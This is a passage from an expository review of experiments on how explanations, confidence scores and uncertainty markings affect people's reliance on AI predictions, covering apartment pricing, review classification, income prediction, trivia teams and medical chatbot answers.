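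The fourth experiment removed that anchor by no longer asking people to guess the model's prediction. Participants saw two odd apartments, the same three-bathroom one and another with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, which the formula priced at $1.14 million. Half of them also saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to consider it. As before, without the message, people who saw the formula corrected both prices less than people who did not see it. People who got the message corrected more, and seeing the formula made no significant difference among them.

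This is decent evidence that attention matters, but it doesn't show that overload was the cause. The message named the facts that people had missed, so it would have helped whatever the reason they missed them. The harm also appeared with only two weights on the screen. If overload were the main cause, eight weights should have been much worse, yet the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of facts on how well people corrected the mistakes. People may instead have found the formula persuasive. Anyone who reads that a bathroom adds $350,000 can see where $1.5 million comes from, and the arithmetic is correct. Before the first experiment, the researchers had considered that people might follow a model more if they understood it.

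The evidence for overload is stronger for ordinary apartments. In both of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, followed it least when following it would have helped, and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers noticed this only after the fact, and again there is another possible explanation. The eight-fact formula subtracted money for extra rooms to offset what it had already added for bathrooms, and some people may have mistaken this for an error.

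The warning worked partly because it appeared only where the model was badly wrong. A real system would need a second program to spot unusual cases, and that program would also flag some apartments that the model had priced well. People might then change good predictions for the worse. The experiment had no false warnings, so we don't know how much harm they would do.

The researchers found the bathroom flaw themselves by reading the formula, and they say this would have been harder with a hidden model. They had time and were looking for a weakness, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee of $2.50 or less, with no bonus for accuracy. Rodríguez's situation was different from both, because he already knew which input was false and only wanted its weight. The experiments therefore do little to justify keeping formulas from auditors or the people they affect,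 but they give a better reason not to show the whole formula to everyone who makes a routine decision. The researchers suggest hiding it until the user asks.

### Explanations that make people agree

These experiments used one kind of model, one neighbourhood and online workers with no training in property, so they don't show whether the problem is wider. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested a different sort of display, explanations of single answers, such as highlighted words, in three tasks with 1,626 people.

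They began with a problem in earlier studies. Many had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time by themselves and 74.6% with an AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it will raise their score, even an explanation that doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

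Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. In two of the tasks, people decided whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and the AI got 84% of these right. The third task used logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), and the AI got 65% of those right. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some people also saw an explanation. For reviews, the system highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. For the LSAT questions, it showed a short written argument. The researchers paid bonuses for accuracy, and on the reviews people could earn the largest bonuses only by beating the AI.

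On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When the AI also explained its answer, they scored 88%. No explanation significantly improved scores over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the overall scores did not show. A review has only two possible labels, so explanations there led people to reject fewer of the AI's correct answers (false alarms) and fewer of its wrong ones (detections). In signal detection terms, people changed their criterion for rejecting an answer, with no clear gain in sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

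Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got these cases right, and everyone learned the correct answer after each review. The researchers suggest that participants relied on the AI less after watching it fail on easy cases. One participant wrote that he followed its advice for a few rounds and stopped after two wrong answers.

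The researchers also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which added the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below about 89%. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes on each set of reviews were in this low-confidence half. People did agree with the AI less there, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of those 25 reviews, so doubting it more could easily lead people to reject as many right answers as wrong ones. People liked the help more when a human had picked the passages highlighted in this display. On beer reviews, 70% of them called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate.

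*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a much broader 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, points the same way. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI to begin with. Including an explanation from the AI made no significant difference. This average covers very different tasks and displays, so a particular explanation may still help in a particular job, but it's unsafe to assume that one will.

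### Thinking first and checking cheaply

One reply is that people accept explanations without thinking, and that a better interface would make them think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, which interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to reason. One version made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third made them click to ask for it.

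People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably drop the versions that worked best.

The third apartment experiment came close to testing the same idea, because people committed to a price before they saw the model. Committing first removed the harm caused by showing the formula, but it did not make showing the formula helpful.

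Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) take a different view in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treating overreliance as a choice about effort. They argue that people have little reason to check an answer if working through the explanation is about as hard as doing the task. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested exit quick to check, people accepted fewer wrong exits. The explanation made little difference in easy mazes because people could quickly check the answer without it. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

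This explains several other results fairly well. Bansal and colleagues found that, among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 17% used them to check the AI on reviews and 2% did so on LSAT questions, where checking takes more work. On reviews, about three in ten used the highlights to read faster, which saves effort by skipping text that might show the AI is wrong.

The apartment formula made it easy to check the model's arithmetic. Anyone could confirm that three bathrooms and 726 square feet come to $1,516,000. But people needed to judge whether a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment is worth $350,000, and the formula didn't help them do that. An explanation is only likely to help if it makes it easier to check whether the answer is right.

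### Newer tests with students and sleep specialists

The apartment experiments first circulated in 2018 and the LSAT study in 2020, and both used systems much weaker than today's. Bansal and colleagues found no program that could write a reasonable explanation of an LSAT answer, so one of them condensed explanations of the correct answers from a preparation book and wrote an argument for each wrong option. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reused those texts and compared them with explanations by ChatGPT-5.

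Their first study used visual puzzles in which students chose which of eight panels completed a grid of shapes. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer but did not improve further after the explanation, when it was 48.8%. Average confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

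The staged design also shows a limit of asking people to answer first. When a student's answer differed from the AI's, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, while the most confident did so 35.9% of the time. Keeping their own answer is useful only if the confident students are usually right, and students who reject bad advice because they are confident will also reject good advice.

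A second study gave 100 students ten puzzles each, chosen so that the AI was right on six. With the AI's help, the students' accuracy rose from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%. Explanations, heatmaps and probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI's answer alone.

The results on the LSAT questions were very different. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions. The researchers again chose the questions so that the AI was right on six.

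| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. In the 2020 study, by contrast, explanations helped with right answers at the expense of wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem because the reader can compare the two directly, whereas readers have to translate a verbal account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. If so, checking would take less effort on the verbal problem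 than on the visual one, the kind of difference that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe.

The expert texts may have done worse for a simpler reason. For the wrong answers, a researcher wrote them to support an option he or she knew to be false. But a language model that has made a mistake may leave the faulty step visible.

I would not rely too heavily on this result, though a reader might say the same of any study with 20 people per group.

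No group answered the LSAT questions without the AI, so we can't tell how many of the wrong answers the students would have caught on their own. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery from errors, and one is probably a copying error. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

All of these participants were students or online workers. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested eight professionals who score sleep recordings. They mark arousals, brief disturbances in the brain's activity that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. Each person scored about twelve hours of recordings, sometimes alone, sometimes with an AI that only marked the events, and sometimes with a transparent version that showed information such as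 the model's confidence and the sensor channels that had most influenced it. The professionals had the AI's help either from the start or only to check their finished scoring.

When the professionals used the AI as a later check, the transparent version improved their detection of individual events by a median of about 30% over the version without explanations. This is the most encouraging result here for explanations among experts. It combines both of the earlier replies, since the professionals had already formed their own view and could compare each marked event with the recording. The researchers had also set the model to miss as few events as possible and accept some false ones, which left the experts the easier job of rejecting bad marks.

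The later check and the transparent version both took more time, and most participants preferred to have help from the start, which was faster. Buçinca and colleagues found the same conflict between liking and accuracy, although here seven of the eight participants said they would adopt the system with few or no changes. Eight people is a very small sample. Kraft and colleagues also report that the AI and its users beat unaided experts, but they scored everyone against the clinical standard used to train the AI, which favours anyone who agrees with the AI.

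In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to try to build trust by explaining opaque models. The paper has about fifty authors, including Brian Lim, who built Laksa. They point out that such explanations usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the original would no longer be opaque and nobody would need the explanation. If it is imperfect, the user may be judging the answer by reasons the original model never used. They want qualified experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead, and people to rely on the system to the extent that it passes.

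The argument is a good warning about explanations like the highlighted words in the review tasks, but the experiments' results don't depend on whether an explanation truly describes how the model works. The apartment formula described exactly how the model worked, yet people who saw it corrected the model less. Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected it more, although nobody established that those explanations described how it had really reached its answers. Whether people catch a mistake seems to depend more on whether the explanation gives them something they can test against the problem in front of them.

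Expert testing would not replace that kind of help either. The apartment model accounted for 82% of the variation in prices and could well have passed a general accuracy test, but it would still have priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $1.5 million. Someone looking at that apartment would have had to notice the error.

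## Income predictions shown with a confidence score

The apartment screen did not flag the strange cases until the researchers added a red message. A confidence score could in principle flag such cases automatically, letting people focus on the predictions with low scores.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, showed a model's confidence scores to people who were predicting whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. The scores affected when people followed the model, but their final answers were no more accurate. The reasons have to do with how models produce such scores and what information people had that the model lacked.

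### How a model arrives at 95%

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as incomes above and below $50,000. A neural network does this by computing a raw number for each category, called a logit. It then turns the logits into shares that add up to one:

confidence in a category = e^(its logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all categories

If the logit for "above" is 3 and the logit for "below" is 0, the shares are about 95% and 5%, and the user sees "above, 95%". This calculation doesn't include how often the model has been right, so the score matches the model's accuracy only if training happens to make it match.

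Training can easily push the scores too high. The usual penalty for each training example is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the correct category, so the penalty for a right answer is 0.22 at 80% confidence and 0.01 at 99%. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, training can still reduce the penalty by raising the network's confidence in those answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found this in an image classifier with 110 layers. Late in training, its penalty on new images rose while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. The network had overfitted, or adjusted too closely to the training examples, which harmed its probabilities but not its choice of labels.

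Guo and colleagues found that larger networks tended to be more overconfident, though they did not claim that size was the cause. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found exceptions to this pattern in some newer families of image classifiers, which were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

Developers can also correct the scores after training. Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, in which developers divide every logit by the same number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on examples the model did not train on. Dividing by 2 would turn the logit of 3 into 1.5 and lower the score from 95% to 82%, without changing the prediction.

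This correction assumes that future cases will resemble the examples used to make it. An income model fitted to an old census may still give 95% confidence of a high income to people in occupations that no longer pay well. The formula also divides 100% among the model's categories, even when none of them fits. For this reason, Laksa's motion classifier split its confidence between standing and cycling when a participant was squatting.

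The model cannot detect other errors in a record. If a clerk enters the wrong level of education, the model computes the same confidence as it would for someone who had that education. The false zeros in Allegheny County and the wrong tick on Glenn Rodríguez's questionnaire were errors of this kind. Even a well-calibrated score only measures how often the prediction is right for similar records, not whether the record itself is accurate.

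### Measuring calibration, and what a bad score costs

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers group predictions into bands by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band, and weight each gap by the band's share of all predictions:

ECE = sum over bands of (share of cases) × |accuracy − confidence|

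Suppose an income model makes 100 predictions, 60 with a score of 95% and 40 with a score of 85%.

| Score shown | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The ECE is only 0.08, but all of the error is in the 85% band, where it can change a sensible person's decision. Suppose a user working alone would get 75% of the cases in that band right. She sees 85%, reasonably concludes that the model is more accurate than she is on these cases, and defers to it. She gets 26 right instead of the 30 she would have gotten alone, because the displayed confidence was too high.

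Besides having a low ECE, a helpful score has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property researchers call discrimination. The model in the example is right 83 times out of 100. If it showed 83% beside every prediction, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help the user tell which 17 to doubt.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared three ways of getting a confidence score for the same 554 moves that GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, made in a collaborative puzzle. Because the moves were the same, their accuracy was identical, but the scores differed in how well they tracked it. Asking the model for its belief in a separate step gave the best combination of calibration and discrimination.

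### Why better-placed trust did not improve income predictions

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, online workers read a few facts about a person from census data, such as occupation and education, and predicted the person's income category. Some then saw a model's prediction and could use it, while others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing its prediction. Some also saw a confidence score, expressed as how many times out of ten the model would be right.

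People who saw the confidence score were more willing to follow the model when its confidence was above about 80% and more sceptical when it was below about 60%, as a designer would hope. A second experiment replaced the score with an explanation of how each fact contributed to the prediction, but the explanation did not adjust people's trust in the same way.

But the scores did not make the final answers more accurate. The people and the model were about equally good at the task and tended to do worse on the same cases. When the model's confidence was low, people usually had little basis for their own judgment, so when they rejected its prediction, they mostly replaced the model's guess with their own.

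Suppose temperature scaling or another method has calibrated the scores in the earlier example, so the display now shows 95% for 60 cases and 65% for the other 40. The user follows the model on the first 60 and decides the other 40 herself.

| User's own accuracy on the 40 hard cases | Right answers out of 100 | Compared with the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57 + 24 = 81 | 2 fewer |
| 65% | 57 + 26 = 83 | No difference |
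| 75% | 57 + 30 = 87 | 4 more |

In the middle row, the score is perfectly calibrated and the user responds to it perfectly, but she still gains nothing. *Why not both?* (2023) uses the term "complementary performance" for cases where a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. The score can only help the user find the cases the model gets wrong. To reach complementary performance, she must also know something relevant to those cases that the model does not.

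In part of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to supply this kind of knowledge by showing participants a person's marital status, which the model was not given. This was evidently not enough to make up for the model's errors. The hotline workers in Allegheny had far more to go on than one extra fact about a stranger.

### Expert trivia players and a score that failed in disagreements

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI systems. The players and the AI systems each had plenty of knowledge that the other lacked. The AI systems tended to be better at precise recall, and the players at cultural references and indirect clues. The question writers aimed for questions that neither could easily answer alone.

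On one type of question, each team of players agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. Each suggestion came with a confidence score and a short explanation. The players and AI together did better than either did alone. In 5.5% of cases, they found the right answer when neither the players nor the AI teammates had it at first.

The confidence scores contributed little. When players and AI disagreed, using the model's confidence to choose between their answers worked about as well as chance. In one case, a team had correctly named nitrogen as the element midway between boron and fluorine. One AI teammate made an arithmetic error and proposed carbon with 93% confidence, while the other proposed nitrogen with 87%. The team kept nitrogen, but would have switched to carbon if it had followed the higher score.

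These systems ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed, and some of the scores were bad. But even a good score would become much less useful when an expert disagrees with the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of the questions where it shows 90%, and an expert is right on 80% of the same questions. If their mistakes are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they will disagree on 28% of the questions. The AI is right and the expert wrong on 18% of the questions, so when they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is 18/28, or about 64%. The display still shows 90%, because the model computed the score without using the expert's answer.

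Teams also failed to take up a correct suggestion from one AI teammate in 64.5% of cases when the other repeated the players' own wrong answer. Overall, though, teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in only 1.7% of cases.

### What happens when the scores are wrong

Most users can't check a model's calibration, so it matters whether they notice when it is poor. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. People alone were right about 65% of the time, and the AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups. The AI's average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

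Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. Most thought the scores were about right. In a second experiment, another 126 people were told at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and were given ten practice photos with the correct answers.

| Average score shown | Adoption of AI advice | Misuse (following wrong advice) | Gain in accuracy from AI |
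|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, no help | 40.5% | 29.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, no help | 57.0% | 28.2% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, no help | 69.6% | 41.3% | 7.2 points |
| 60%, users told | 44.9% | 32.1% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, users told | 58.8% | 29.1% | 12.5 points |
| 80%, users told | 46.1% | 31.6% | 8.0 points |

When the AI's average confidence score was off by ten points, people lost around 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Telling people about the error helped about three-quarters of them recognise it and reduced overreliance on the overconfident AI. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, so the gain in accuracy hardly changed. They had come to distrust the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers had not got worse.

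The wording of the message may have contributed to this. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The wording can't be the full explanation, because the message about underconfidence overstated the gap in the same way. If people had taken that message literally, they would have followed the underconfident AI much more often than before, but they didn't.

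People do better when they can learn from a long run of outcomes. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour in a one-second animation of moving dots. There were secretly equal numbers of dots in each colour, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. After each judgement, people learned whether they had been right.

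With overconfident scores, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with ordinary scores. Their detection rate rose from 38% to 81%, and by the end they wrongly flagged only 8% of the AI's right answers. (This report calls these false alarms, but Li and Steyvers use the term in the reverse sense.) Underconfident scores gave similar results. People did worse with a reversed score, which was high when the AI was likely to be wrong. Their accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of them never learned to use the score, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

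Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation. If c is the score on the screen and v is the accuracy a person expects, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to the score. After each outcome, both shift in proportion to how surprising it was. A person who takes every score at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. The estimated starting averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, although people varied a great deal. With those averages, a score of 90% gives an expected accuracy of about 89%, and 10% gives about 29%. So people seem to begin by believing high scores and discounting low ones, the opposite of what would help them catch errors in an overconfident system.

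The study doesn't justify leaving calibration to users. The researchers made the scores far more informative than usual, so that an ideal observer could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. Participants also saw the correct answer immediately, whereas someone screening loan applications or child-welfare reports may wait years to learn the outcome, and in many cases never learns it.

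### The case for exaggerating

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue that accurate confidence scores may not be the best ones to show. They start from the observation that people often ignore good advice. In their data, participants left their answers essentially unchanged about half the time, even though they knew the advice was about 80% accurate. One of the four tasks was again to predict incomes from census records. Participants got 70.1% of those right alone and 73.6% after advice, well short of what they would have scored by copying the advice.

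The researchers trained a small model on these responses to predict how people react to advice. They used it to find a distortion of the scores that would lead to the best final answers. The distortion changed how sure the AI appeared, but never which answer it recommended. One setting the paper uses for illustration adds 1 to the log-odds of every score, so a true 60% appears as 80% and a true 90% as 96%. On all four tasks, people who saw exaggerated scores did better than people who saw the accurate ones.

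This seems to contradict the city-photo experiment, where an extra ten points did harm. The difference may be due to how much better the AI's advice was than people's own answers. When the AI outperforms its users by ten points, as on the census task, pushing them towards its advice corrects more underreliance than it causes overreliance. With the city photos, the AI's advantage was only five points, so there was less to gain. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies also differed in how people gave their answers.

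In any case, exaggeration makes people more accurate by making them agree more, much as the explanations in the review experiments did. It is a poor way to help them catch errors, because it hides the low scores that would have told them where to look. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use. (The "AI" in their study was also really the average answer of earlier participants.)

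### Honest doubt and a worse impression

In *Investigating intelligibility for uncertain context-aware applications*, Lim and Dey (2011) ran a large controlled study of two apps, one that sensed location and one that recognised sounds. They varied how certain each app was and whether it gave explanations. Explanations improved people's impressions of an app with high certainty, but worsened their impressions of an app that behaved appropriately with low certainty. This might also tempt a company to exaggerate its app's certainty.

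A well-calibrated app will often show users a correct answer together with a reason to doubt it, because six in ten of the answers it gives at 60% confidence are right. An app that hid its uncertainty would make a better impression, but its users would be less able to spot the four that are wrong. The study measured opinions and understanding, so it does not show that explanations made anyone worse at finding errors.

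### Numbers, words, ranges and warnings

The experiments so far mostly used a percentage or its equivalent. A user can compare a number with her own record, and an auditor can check it against outcomes. However, a number can also look more exact than it is. In the 85% band of the earlier example, "85%" and "right 17 times out of 20" would be equally false, but the version with counts makes clear how often the predictions would have to be right.

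Some displays show a probability for every option. Cohen and colleagues found that students rated these probabilities clearer than explanations on the visual puzzles. Students who saw the probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for students who read a language model's explanation. However, with 20 students in each group, the differences in recovery across the displays narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

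Words such as "probably" are easier to read than numbers and take up less room, but one person may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%. Nobody can check whether such a display is calibrated until its designers decide what probability each word stands for. Li and colleagues say they did not test verbal confidence, so it is unclear whether people would notice overconfident words more readily than overconfident numbers.

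Ranges suit predictions of amounts. If a model estimates a salary at $52,000, a range of $41,000 to $63,000 shows that the person could earn more or less than $50,000. For a yes-or-no prediction, a range has to describe the score itself, as in "between 60% and 75%". This better reflects the uncertainty when few similar cases exist, but it gives the user another number to interpret.

A warning that appears only below a threshold requires the least effort from users. In the example, a warning on every score under 90% would mark 40 predictions, including 14 of the 17 errors. A user who rechecked only the marked predictions would see most of the errors, along with 26 predictions that were right. The warning works here even though the scores are miscalibrated, because the less reliable predictions still have lower scores. But a designer who trusted the scores and set the threshold at 80% would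 mark no predictions. Users may well also take the absence of a warning as a sign that a prediction is right, which would make the three errors in the top band harder to catch.

Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations worked on a similar principle, and they reduced agreement without significantly improving accuracy. The threshold could also be used more strictly, to determine whose answer counts. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been under a rule that used the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the student's own answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. They calculated this after the fact from those students' answers, so the rule needs to be tested with new people. The rule also leaves the AI's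 confident errors uncorrected. It would have corrected 31.2% of the AI's mistakes, fewer than the students corrected themselves.

Adding an explanation of the AI's uncertainty seems to make little difference to how confident people feel in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with AI advice that came with high or low certainty. They were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Their average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 whether or not they also read an explanation of the uncertainty.

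The trivia players also knew each system's record. On questions where the AI teammates could answer without permission, teams could mute one that they no longer trusted. One was muted after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ. Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team would mute a teammate, and Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting. Teams usually muted later than they should have, after wrong answers had already lost them points.

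## Medical answers with uncertain passages marked

One confidence score can cover an income prediction, which makes a single claim, but a chatbot's reply to a medical question may make a dozen claims, some far more likely to be wrong than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug dupilumab for asthma before chronic rhinosinusitis, a lasting inflammation of the nose and sinuses. The model wrongly answered no. Its reply also included two paragraphs about clinical trials and the manufacturer's priorities, parts of which may well be true.

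A single score for a reply like this is hard to interpret. Suppose a reply makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the score could accurately be given as 95% or 60%. Another reply might make nine claims that are certainly right and one with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all of it is right is also 60%, but the reader only needs to check one sentence, and the score doesn't show which one.

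### Estimating uncertainty in generated text

To mark the doubtful passages, an interface needs a number for each of them. One source is the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a word made of several tokens, Villavicencio and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities:

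uncertainty of a word = 1 − e^(average log probability of its tokens)

A word might have three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their logarithms are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223, which average −0.341. Since e^(−0.341) is 0.71, the screen shows 29% uncertainty. Multiplying the probabilities would give 0.36, but then long words would look uncertain just because they have more tokens.

Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. If "doctor" and "physician" fit a sentence equally well, each may get a probability near 50%, and the screen will mark the word even though the fact is not in doubt. Users probably want to know how likely the statement is to be true, as Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Token probabilities can also be high in false statements. Each one depends on the text so far, so once the model has wrongly written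 that the asthma approval came second, the words that elaborate on this mistake may all have high probabilities.

Another method is to ask the model how sure it is. The model can write a percentage next to its answer, or a program can show it the answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability it assigns to "true". Both questions are directly about the facts, and both can be used for a single claim or a whole reply. But a model can also be wrong about its own accuracy, and Kim and colleagues note that studies often find language models overconfident.

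A program can also ask a model the same question several times and compare the replies. If seven out of ten replies put the asthma approval first and three put it second, the program can report 70% agreement. Grouping the replies by meaning largely prevents synonyms such as "doctor" and "physician" from counting as disagreement. However, asking repeatedly takes several times as much computing, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

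### Marks on words, reasoning steps or the whole answer

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how such numbers affect readers. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight yes-or-no questions, each with a reply that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of the replies were right and four were wrong. Everyone could open linked sources or search Google before answering.

All four groups of 48 saw the same replies. The first group saw them with no uncertainty marked. The second saw a red bar with a percentage for the whole reply. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red and could choose how uncertain a word had to be before it was shaded.

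| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Implied detection rate | Implied false-alarm rate | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 48.3% | 16.9% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 46.0% | 22.6% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 47.7% | 18.5% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 41.8% | 12.2% | 4.16 |

The figures for agreement, accuracy and confidence are estimated averages from the researchers' statistical model. The two implied rates are approximate and follow from agreement and accuracy, because half the replies were wrong and each question had only two possible answers. The detection rate is accuracy minus agreement plus 50 points, and the false-alarm rate is 150 points minus the sum of accuracy and agreement. The paper's separate results for right and wrong replies don't all fit its overall results.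 For example, the link-click rate in the steps group is 31.8% overall, but 11.8% for right replies and 20.4% for wrong ones.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Marking words made people agree with the AI significantly more often, and the implied rates suggest that they accepted more of both its right and its wrong replies. Sensitivity (d′) was nearly unchanged, at about 0.92 with no marks and 0.96 with marked words. Highlighted words had much the same effect in the review experiments of Bansal and colleagues.

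Villavicencio and colleagues think the shading reassured readers about individual parts of an answer, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it visual noise. Shading single words also does little to encourage readers to compare sentences, which is how they could catch some errors. One wrong reply described Benadryl as an antihistamine and Rhinocort as a corticosteroid spray, then concluded that Benadryl did not contain more antihistamine.

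Marking the steps, by contrast, made people less likely to check outside sources. People in this group clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported basing more of their answers on the AI. The researchers suspect that people treated the diagram itself as a check and so felt less need for an outside one.

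Skipping checks seems to have done them little harm, since their accuracy was about the same. But the checks may not have been very useful in this experiment. Participants complained of broken and irrelevant links, and one who reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident got only half the questions right. With better sources, checking less could do more harm. Sometimes the screen already showed a useful clue. A wrong reply claimed that the FDA had approved spironolactone for acne, but the sources listed below it included "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". Off-label means the regulator has not approved the drug for that use.

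The bar for the whole answer gave some indication of whether a reply was wrong. It showed 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% uncertainty for the four wrong replies, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. But it was least helpful in the middle of the scale, where the wrong reply about spironolactone scored 55% and a right one about eye inflammation scored 52%. One participant said a figure around 50% meant having to "really dig" to check the reply. People who saw the bar became less confident in their own answers but didn't agree with the AI significantly less.

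The bar may also have been confusing. If 87% uncertainty means an 87% chance of error, the opposite answer to a yes-or-no question is much more likely to be right. Yet the reply about dupilumab gave arguments for its answer and almost no caveats. Some participants said they did not understand where the percentages came from.

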